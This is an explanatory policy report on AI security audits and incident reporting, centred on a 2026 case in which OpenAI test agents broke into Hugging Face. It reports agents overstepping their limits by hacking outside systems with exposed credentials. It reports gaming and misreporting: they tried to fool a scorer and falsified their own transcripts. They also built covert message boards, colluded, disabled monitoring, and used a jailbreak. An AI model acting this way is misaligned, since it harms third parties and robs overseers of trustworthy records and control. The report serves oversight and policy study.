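# National-security audits of AI developers and the argument that compulsory incident reporting discourages disclosure

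## What a security audit and an incident report are, and why they are debated together

In a national-security audit of an AI developer, a government examines the company's models, security or internal controls, or has someone else do so, because of risks to the state. An incident report is a notice from the company to a government body that something has gone wrong. Both concern frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

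Policy papers had proposed both security audits and incident reports before 2026. The proposals became pressing that summer, when AI agents (models connected to software tools so they can carry out long tasks with little supervision) from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked their way onto the open internet. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Most of what the public learned about these events came from the companies. That left open whether governments should inspect the companies, and whether a law compelling companies to report incidents would make them less willing to look for any.

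### How cyber capability made AI a matter for the state

Repairing a program and breaking into it both start with finding a flaw, so an AI model that is good at finding flaws is useful to defenders and attackers alike. Its developer can train it to refuse suspicious requests, or offer the strongest version only to vetted customers, but the skill remains in the model, and anyone who steals a copy gets the skill too.

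The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does research for the US Congress, gathered the evidence on both uses in *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026). It found that AI improves phishing messages and faked audio or video, and that attackers have begun to use agents to carry out several stages of an attack with little human input. In one of its two examples, from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign against devices that had weak passwords and no second login step, getting in with credentials stolen in earlier incidents. The campaign needed no new kind of attack, but AI gave the attacker more reach than they would have had alone. In the other example, from June, an attacker set up several agents that looked for new techniques in published security research, tried malicious code against different security products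 in a test environment and reported the results.

GAO reports that defenders use the same technology to analyze network traffic and find vulnerabilities in source code. But the experts it consulted also said that no widely accepted criteria exist for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defense, and several complained of fragmented regulation and too little data sharing. GAO's knowledge of the two attacks came from industry reporting. Its assessment supports the worry behind audits of frontier developers, but none of its 16 policy options is such an audit. The options mostly address organizations that buy and run AI tools.

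Foreign competition adds to the worry. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that by most assessments China either already has comparable models or is slightly less than a year from having them. If those assessments are right, a government has reason to care both what American models can do and whether anyone could steal them.

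Some people in the field doubt the more alarming forecasts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents might assemble a network of hijacked computers able to take over the internet. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning", partly because Amodei had not explained how such a network would work or survive. But the security professionals interviewed for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) also questioned how OpenAI and Anthropic contain their models, and pointed to the absence of federal oversight or truly independent review. People who doubt the forecasts can still support outside audits, and Martin's complaint that companies issue dire warnings with little transparency is, if anything, a reason to do so.

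### The three American agencies

Three US agencies would have some part in any such scheme, and their powers differ a good deal.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows the new name it took between May and October 2026. The federal government now says "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) quotes some experts who consider the change more aspirational than accurate. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It is also the industry's main point of contact in government and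 is instructed to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Its role differs from a regulator's, and a developer that dislikes the terms of an agreement can decline to sign.

The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and also works on cyber defense. It has a Super Intelligence Security Center and knows things about hostile states' activities that a civilian tester would not. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is its civilian counterpart in cyber defense and receives organizations' reports of cyberattacks. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). The rule implementing the law was still awaiting White House review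 on November 10 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

### Four examinations that go by the name of audit

A politician who calls for an audit of an AI company may mean any of four things.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, usually before its release. Examiners might give the model a program with a hidden flaw and see whether it finds the flaw and writes working attack code. They need access to the model, time and computing power. They also learn more from a version that will not refuse requests, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, confirms that developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. Success shows that the model has the skill, but failure does not prove that it lacks it, because the model might have done better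 with different instructions or tools. The evaluation also does not show how the company stores the model or what its staff do with it before release.

A government may instead want to know whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the model. To find out, examiners check the company's defenses against theft and intrusion. They need network plans, access records, source code, conversations with the security staff and, ideally, permission to attack the network themselves. They can find unpatched servers, or employees with needless access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would copy), but they cannot rule out that a more skilled intruder could get in. Companies have made voluntary promises about security. RAND, a research organization that often works for the US government, noted that these promises may be inadequate because of competitive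 pressure and inconsistent practice, but also that overly strict requirements could hold back innovation and shut out small firms.

A controls audit, by contrast, deals with dangers that come from inside the company's systems. The examiners check that the company's monitoring, containment and security measures work as it says they do. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices issued in October, gives a fair idea of what there is to check. It advises developers to give agents only the access a task requires, route any network traffic through a monitored gateway, keep the means to terminate an agent's activity quickly, and validate the monitors. An auditor can turn each of these into a test, for example by staging a forbidden connection and timing how long the alarm takes. The auditor needs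 logs of agent activity, the configuration and code of the controls, the record of past alerts, and access to the people who handled them. Access to the model alone is no use. The auditor cannot watch everything, so a clean result covers only the systems and weeks sampled. It may also soon be out of date, because a routine change to a network can create a misconfiguration, and the agencies advise developers to expect that agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations.

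An incident investigation begins with a known event and works backwards to what happened and why. Investigators need the logs from the time, the agents' recorded outputs, the exact version of the model, the staff on duty and, if the agents reached someone else's computers, the victim's records. They can establish the sequence of events and often a cause, but their findings depend heavily on whether the company kept the evidence. Running the agents again may not reproduce the event, because AI agents do not behave identically on every run. An investigation also does not show how many similar events went unnoticed.

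*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that examiners should combine such work and judge the company as a whole. It calls drawing conclusions about a company's overall risk from tests of one model in isolation an "abstraction error", because harm can arise from a model that the company uses only internally. Under its proposal, auditors would see model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and would interview staff. The paper grades the resulting confidence on four levels. At the lowest level, which was the most that audits achieved as of January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They can rule out deception by the company on anything that matters only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is yet technically or organizationally feasible. Audits required by a law passed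 today would therefore still depend a good deal on trusting the company.

Brundage and colleagues would have private auditors, both for-profit and non-profit, do most of the auditing, partly so that society doesn't have to rely entirely on governments for the necessary expertise. A private firm's examination is a national-security audit only when the firm works for a government and addresses the state's concerns. A state examiner may know which foreign intelligence services are trying to get in and may be able to work with classified material, while a private one may find it easier to hire people who understand the models.

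### What counts as an incident, and who hears of it

The October guidance defines a control incident as an event in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set. The event need not harm an outsider. If an attacker planted the instruction, for example in a web page that the agent read, the action does not count as uninstructed. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The press release from NSA (2026) describes control incidents more narrowly, as actions "with real-world impacts", so a company relying on it might not report an escape that never left its own test machines.

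Control incidents are caused by an AI system, whereas cybersecurity incidents target a computer system or its data, so the two overlap only partly. When an agent breaks into another company's server, the developer has had a control incident and the other company a cybersecurity incident. If the agent instead makes an unauthorized payment, there may be no cybersecurity incident. Reporting rules written for victims of hacking will therefore miss some control incidents, and for others will put the duty to report on the party that knows least about the cause.

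The October guidance has separate practices for telling affected parties, government and the public, and the consequences for a company differ in each case.

A confidential report to government goes to an agency that can warn others or look for a pattern. Where the law requires reporting, legislators define what qualifies, but the company first judges whether an event fits the definition, and a regulator or prosecutor may punish a failure to report. Under voluntary guidance, the company decides whether and what to report and faces no penalty for not reporting. Companies care about confidentiality because a useful report may describe how their systems work. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for agents, names fear of exposing intellectual property as a cause of under-reporting. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response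 for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from an association of leading developers, distinguishes formal reports, which go one way from company to authority, from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. The Forum wants rule-makers to avoid accidentally making that exchange trigger a reporting duty.

Notice to the affected party has a more immediate purpose, because the owner of a compromised server needs to know which machines to clean and which passwords to change. Contracts and data-breach laws may require this notice. Otherwise, the developer decides whether to notify. The recipient cannot fine anyone, but it can sue, end a contract or go to the press.

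Public disclosure reaches customers, investors, journalists and every regulator at once, and no one can take it back. It can also change behavior. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) cites evidence that US mines had fewer injuries after their operators had to include safety records in their financial filings, and that AI providers reduced disparities in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published them. But a duty to report incidents does not necessarily make them public. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities that supervise the market, but not to the public.

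Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that governments should first settle which decisions a report is supposed to inform, because those decisions determine its deadline and contents. A report meant to stop an intrusion in progress must arrive in less than a week to be of any use, but one meant to explain why a containment system failed may be useless if it is filed after only a day, because nobody will have found the cause by then.

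### Where the two debates meet

If the law compels a company to report the incidents it finds, and regulators, plaintiffs or competitors can use those reports against it, then every search for incidents puts the company at risk. It can reduce that risk by searching less, writing less down or classifying fewer events as incidents, which leaves the government knowing less even though the rule was meant to inform it.

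Lawyers call this a chilling effect, meaning that a rule discourages conduct it was not meant to prevent. The usual proposed remedy is a safe harbor, a legal promise that if a company reports in a set way, the report will not be used against it or its penalties will be lighter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggested that reporting systems may work better with safe harbors or other incentives, and that a government could make reporting compulsory for developers and voluntary for users of their models.

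A safe harbor makes it less risky for a company to report what it has found, but does less about problems the company never looked for. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the route into a public incident database as a series of filters: someone must recognize the harm as an AI failure, the record must reach a person who reports it, and the database must pick up the report. When an agent escapes its restrictions inside a developer's own test environment, the developer controls the first two filters, because no victim will complain and no journalist will see the incident. If the developer files no reports, the agency cannot tell whether its containment is excellent or its monitors are switched off.

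A controls audit can check whether a company detects and reports incidents. Auditors can ask what share of agent activity the monitors covered, stage a violation to see whether anyone notices, and compare the alerts in the logs with the reports the company sent. A capability evaluation doesn't test this, and an incident investigation won't start if nobody has reported an incident. Audits also depend on incident reports. Brundage and colleagues want serious incidents to trigger a new review because an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Auditors who never hear of an incident will keep vouching for controls that have already failed. But if auditors pass their findings to an agency that can fine companies, the companies may have the same reason to keep sparse records as they do under a reporting law.

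## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, 2026. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on July 16. OpenAI did not realize that its own agents were responsible until July 20, although some of its staff had seen signs of trouble since May. Whether OpenAI disclosed its role voluntarily, and what consequences it faced for doing so, depends on who knew what on each of those dates.

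### What OpenAI's staff had already seen

The technical report that OpenAI published on August 26 is the fullest account of the preceding months. It is the company's own account, although OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate the key findings.

On May 8, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages, but failed and left a stray file there. Four days later, another agent left a note on the same service asking others to upload a different file that it needed. More agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By May 26, agents had reached the internet, partly by using information they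 had shared with one another. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access.

The next warning came during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. On June 26 agents taking the test gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue, and it did until the agents' traffic knocked the service out late on July 4. On July 5 responders discovered how much control the agents had, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw on July 6 and resumed its cyber tests on July 7.

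According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at this point that the message board existed, or see why communication between agents mattered. The responders had identified the board on June 27, but that information had not reached the leaders who needed it. A duty to report might therefore have made no difference, but an auditor who compared the June alert with what the staff did about it might have caught the problem. The takeover of the package service would probably count as a control incident under the guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October, but that guidance did not exist in June.

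### Two investigations of one break-in

On July 8 agents set up a new message board by a different method and got back onto the internet. Over the following days they found login credentials that other people had left exposed online, and used them, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to get further in. They ran commands on Hugging Face's live servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, and a research prototype, which did most of the damage. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the test.

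Hugging Face found the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring and reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events. When it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had already notified law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible. The agency it notified was apparently the FBI. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said Hugging Face had called the bureau before it heard from OpenAI about the agents. After OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote that the company had suspected a frontier developer because the agent was so sophisticated, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

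OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems, where agents had gained administrator control of a group of machines, but nobody yet connected this with Hugging Face. On July 20 responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on a third company's service, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

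OpenAI announced its agents' role the next day. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the July 19 alert, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that OpenAI had detected the attack on Hugging Face. It had not, and it needed Hugging Face's records to connect the activity to the attack.

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs on July 20 and had reportedly shut down the prototype's whole family of models by July 23. But it then found another version still running, which it shut down on July 29, a week after it told the public about the incident.

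### What came out, and from whom

OpenAI described its July 21 findings as preliminary. It named GPT-5.6 Sol, acknowledged the prototype and said it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse, but it did not mention the message boards or the warnings of May and June. Those facts came out over the next five weeks, some of them first from other people. An executive at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, confirmed a second victim to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization, summarized what OpenAI's researchers told the Black Hat security conference in August.

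| Date | What became public | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | An AI agent of unknown origin had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| July 21 | The agent ran on OpenAI models that were undergoing a test | OpenAI |
| July 25 | OpenAI had taken days to notice, and an agent had earlier left notes on how to escape its restrictions | Unnamed people, to Reuters |
| July 28 | The agents had also broken into assets belonging to a Modal customer | A Modal executive, to Reuters and Axios |
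| July 28 | The agents had used exposed credentials for accounts on four other services | OpenAI |
| August 5 | Agents had been leaving one another messages since May and had caused the July 4 outage | OpenAI's researchers, as the Center for AI Safety recounted |
| August 26 | Staff had traced an alert to the agents on June 27 and let the test continue | OpenAI |

Reuters' sources described the agent's notes eleven days before OpenAI discussed the message boards in public. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that its story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not say what they were when asked. The most embarrassing detail, the decision of June 27, came from OpenAI itself, and Hugging Face could not have found it in its own logs.

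OpenAI's August account still left things out. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had not published the instructions its researchers gave the agents, and that its account was less technical than the one Hugging Face had released on July 29. OpenAI also did not name the company whose service the agents used for storage. It conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and wrote that it was still reviewing how it responds when agents misbehave in training and testing.

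### METR's investigation

OpenAI also invited in two staff members from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI between July 29 and August 16. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI had them back twice, first to clear up questions about how it had compiled the data and then to give them a more complete set. They worked mainly from a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from the largest message board, and from about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimated was worth about $400,000.

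OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that about 1,200 of them communicated on the board and about 700 went on to take part in the attack. Both numbers are approximate because the data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity and the researchers, who had too much to read themselves, delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they called "often-unreliable".

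Wijk and colleagues also changed the explanation of why the attack happened. OpenAI had said in July that its models were after the test's solutions. The researchers found that the agents, many of which had been given impossible tasks by mistake, had worked out within hours how to produce the correct answers. But the agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and fool it. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI had never built that check. Many of the agents recognized that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks and joined anyway.

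The agents also studied how to falsify their own records, and about 7 percent of the transcripts the team evaluated contained some successful falsification. All the cases the researchers saw were small, but they matter for auditing such systems because the investigation depended on those records.

OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry, which covered June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the transcripts the researchers reviewed date from July 7 or later. The inquiry excluded the incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, how the company had investigated, and its plans to prevent a repeat. The researchers did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not try to confirm it. Because they were studying the agents' behavior, they left open the questions an auditor of OpenAI's controls would have started with: why the staff let the June test continue, why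 nobody at OpenAI noticed the July attack as it happened, and whether the new safeguards will work.

OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information from the published text, apart from the broad scope and terms of the engagement. It allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the researchers' private report had more than a hundred. The researchers stated at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, which is some reassurance, though readers have to take their word for it.

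METR has since argued for a much broader inquiry. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it wants independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done worse under other conditions. The investigators would then look for the causes in training and judge whether the developer's remedies address them. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. In the OpenAI case, its researchers made some progress on the questions about deception and collusion, but examining the causes in training and the remedies was outside their remit or not possible in six days.

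Wijk and colleagues also revealed in a footnote that they had worried a critical report might lead developers not to invite outsiders after the next serious incident. They wrote that this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. So concern about discouraging disclosure had already influenced a published account of the incident, without any law or penalty being involved. Investigators who depend on a company's invitation will probably always face this pressure. A legal right of entry would reduce it, but the company might then volunteer less.

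### The political and legal response

On July 30, fifteen people, most of them from groups that work on AI policy or safety, wrote to President Trump asking for a federal investigation supported by independent auditors. They wanted it to find out how the breach had happened, whether existing safeguards and reporting mechanisms were adequate, and how to prevent another breach. They credited OpenAI with reporting the incident diligently, but complained that the government had a limited view of what frontier models can do and had released no clear process for evaluating the dangers.

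Many members of Congress also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, in a letter led by Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, according to the Center for AI Safety. By then, Anthropic had searched its records and disclosed break-ins by its models. Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development altogether.

On September 10, after OpenAI published its technical report, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, announced an investigation. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he was responding to the report's findings and that he called it "reckless" not to have taken more drastic action once researchers knew the agents had gone rogue. He sent OpenAI 16 questions, with answers due by October 1, and requested a wide range of documents. He also complained that OpenAI had "redacted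 many important details" and, according to Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, that the outside investigators had only limited visibility into what led to the attack and what came after it.

The same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information that would let them assess its models' safety and risks. His was the closest of these requests to a national-security audit. OpenAI replied to both senators that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

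California went furthest, with its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opening an investigation after the attack and suing OpenAI on November 16. Bonta alleged in the complaint that OpenAI had knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). His two main arguments are that OpenAI's risky practices amount to a public nuisance under state law and that its promises about safety were deceptive (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from those practices. OpenAI responded that the state had singled it out over a problem that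 every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published.

### Did OpenAI pay for its candor?

There is a fair case that officials used OpenAI's voluntary disclosures against it. Hawley acted on a report that OpenAI had chosen to publish, and Bonta used two further disclosures against the company. Early in October OpenAI had reported that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. As far as anyone knows, no victim was about to expose either fact. OpenAI also had much to lose by speaking in July. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington that week to press for a speedy rollout of its latest model. Reuters reported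 that its executives were preparing for a possible stock market listing.

But the July announcement is poor evidence that OpenAI chose to be open. Hugging Face had published its notice and gone to law enforcement before OpenAI knew it was involved. Hugging Face's investigators had the name of an OpenAI server in their records, and its chief executive already suspected a frontier developer. OpenAI might have delayed, or settled matters privately with Hugging Face, but it could hardly have counted on keeping its involvement secret. It is unclear how much the FBI added to the pressure, since the bureau declined to comment and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. Whether the law in California or Europe also required a report is a separate question.

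OpenAI had more freedom over what it disclosed in August. Reuters' sources had already mentioned notes left by an agent and tests run with monitoring systems disconnected, so some of the story might have leaked anyway. But the exact sequence of alerts and the June 27 advice not to stop the test were in OpenAI's records. The company had the most freedom over what it disclosed in October about disabled monitors. The evidence that candor was punished therefore gets stronger with each disclosure, and someone who looks only at July will underestimate it.

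Bonta's nuisance claim is about how OpenAI built and tested its models, and his deception claim is about what it promised. OpenAI could have faced both even if it had said nothing and Hugging Face had traced the attack itself. Bonta does not ask the court to penalize the company for coming forward. He and Hawley both complain that it disclosed too little, which if anything gives companies a reason to publish more.

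A company's lawyers may not find that distinction very comforting. The attack is easier to call foreseeable if one knows about the warnings in May and June, and OpenAI disclosed the details of those warnings. California could have demanded the same records in its investigation, but it would have had to know what to ask for. Disclosure helps a plaintiff in this way, but the liability comes from the break-in itself, so a rule could limit that help and leave the liability unchanged.

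So far the visible effect on OpenAI's behavior is small. It published the October and November findings after Hawley had opened his inquiry, which suggests that political scrutiny alone did not stop it from disclosing. But a company under investigation has reasons to look cooperative, and it is too soon after the California suit to tell whether OpenAI or its competitors will publish less.

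## Government testing of cyber capabilities before release

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the US government already had one scheme for testing frontier models and was building a second. In the first, CAISI tests models under agreements with five companies. The second, which President Trump ordered on June 2, is led by the NSA and covers only hacking ability. Both schemes are voluntary and rely on capability evaluations, which reveal little about how well a developer contains its models.

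### CAISI's agreements with five companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements with CAISI since August 2024. CAISI announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on May 5, 2026. By then it had renegotiated the first two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. NIST reported the same day that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. The agreements also cover testing after release and in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, so NSA staff could presumably have worked on these tests without a new scheme.

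CAISI does this testing on a small budget. Congress gave it $10 million for 2026, according to ARI's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a request from members of the House of Representatives for full funding. IFP, a think tank, puts the year's total at about $15 million by adding part of a loan from a federal technology fund. It estimates that even a limited center, able to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, needs $26 million a year. The administration has asked for $28 million for 2027, according to NIST budget slides (2026). That would exceed IFP's minimum, but the purpose stated in the slides is to speed up innovation and spread American AI abroad, so testing may not get all of it. METR's team accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use for its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. If CAISI spent its whole 2026 appropriation on model use, it could cover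 25 inquiries of that size.

It is also unclear how much of CAISI's work the public will see. The center has published comparisons of Chinese and American models and reported security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, responded in *CAISI Letter* to press reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. He praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI continue working alongside the agency and keep publishing as much as possible, because other researchers build on the results.

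### The executive order of June 2

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities. A benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing models. The agencies also had to set a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

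The wording leaves some doubt about who then applies the threshold to a particular model. On a narrow reading, the NSA's director only sets the threshold, and "the Federal Government" decides which models reach it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes the broader view that the director does both, and Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) also describes the director as deciding which systems qualify.

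The agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A company can ask whether a model it is still developing counts as covered. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. The aim is to let operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, use the model for defense early.

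Under the order, the 30 days run up to a model's release to partners, although news reports often describe them as a period before wider release. A company that gave its partners a model two months before selling it could therefore be giving it to the government three months before the public got it. The 30-day limit is a compromise. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), noted that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14.

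The order also rules out using this section to require a license or permit for new models. But a company cannot opt out of the benchmark. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, who objected that "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all" and that developers can neither see nor contest the test behind it. In practice, the NSA would need a developer's help to test an unreleased model, though it could buy access once the model was on sale. The order attaches no penalty to the label. It also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer could not rely on the order to challenge what it saw as a mistake by the NSA.

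### What the government has put in place

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. It did not publish the framework. A White House official told reporters that unclassified material was not necessarily something to "broadcast" to everyone, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

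Some of the contents came out the next day, when officials briefed companies on the document. People briefed on the meetings told Solender and Curi that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks. It apparently does not clearly define state-of-the-art capabilities or national-security risks. During the review, the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. Fortune (2026) reported that companies at the White House agreed to the arrangement, but that those not invited still did not know what was in it.

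By late August the NSA was talking with leading developers. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, would not name the companies or say whether any had provided an unreleased model, and Defense One concluded that his remarks did not establish that the program was fully operational. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit in early September against federal agencies over the scheme, which the advocacy group Protect Democracy had criticized. The framework was still unpublished a week later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October the Federation of American Scientists objected that there were still no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. There is public evidence that the scheme exists and that companies have agreed to it, but not of what any test found.

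### The Fable 5 directive

Meanwhile, the government had acted against a model without waiting for the framework. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had strong hacking skills, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted partners. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from providing either model to any foreign national. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off every customer.

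The government did not publish the directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out, so its reasons are known only from reporting. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* traces it to concern about Chinese access to Mythos and to a call from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. According to people familiar with the finding, it let Fable write proofs of concept, which are short programs showing that someone can exploit a flaw. An attacker can turn such a program into a weapon, but defenders also routinely write them to confirm that a flaw is real and that a repair works.

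Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the decision. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who organized the letter, said Amazon's findings did not appear to be unique to Anthropic's models. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw a copy of the findings, wrote that they involved prompts for defensive work and no mass exploitation. She did not think Anthropic could fix the problem without making the model less useful to defenders. More broadly, the signatories worried that the precedent could lead developers who fear punishment for a model that finds flaws to remove that ability, while Chinese developers keep it.

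The ban also cut off some of the people best placed to test the models. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to Mythos, and parts of the NSA lost it for a time. Commerce ended the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, had already advised developers to consider whether they needed controls to check their users' nationality.

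It is hard to judge whether the government overreacted without seeing what else it knew. If officials had intelligence that China was obtaining Mythos, the jailbreak may have been the lesser reason for the shutdown. But on the public evidence, one company's finding led to the worldwide shutdown of another company's product within days of its release, and Axios' account mentions no government test that confirmed the danger. This is a decent argument for the June 2 scheme, because an agreed threshold and a month of private testing would have let officials raise the problem before customers depended on the model, and would have given Anthropic something specific to respond to. The episode also gives companies a reason to be careful about whom they tell when they find a jailbreak in their own model or someone else's.

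### Senator Warner's statement and the case for the NSA

The main argument for having security agencies test models is that they know things civilian testers don't. The NSA routinely breaks into foreign networks, and it knows which American systems hostile states are trying to enter. It can also test a model against networks that outside evaluators aren't allowed to access.

The government has apparently tested Mythos's cyber capabilities. On June 11 Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he had heard from General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, that Mythos had got into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks. Warner was arguing that testing before release should be compulsory, and the remark, if accurate, helps his case a good deal.

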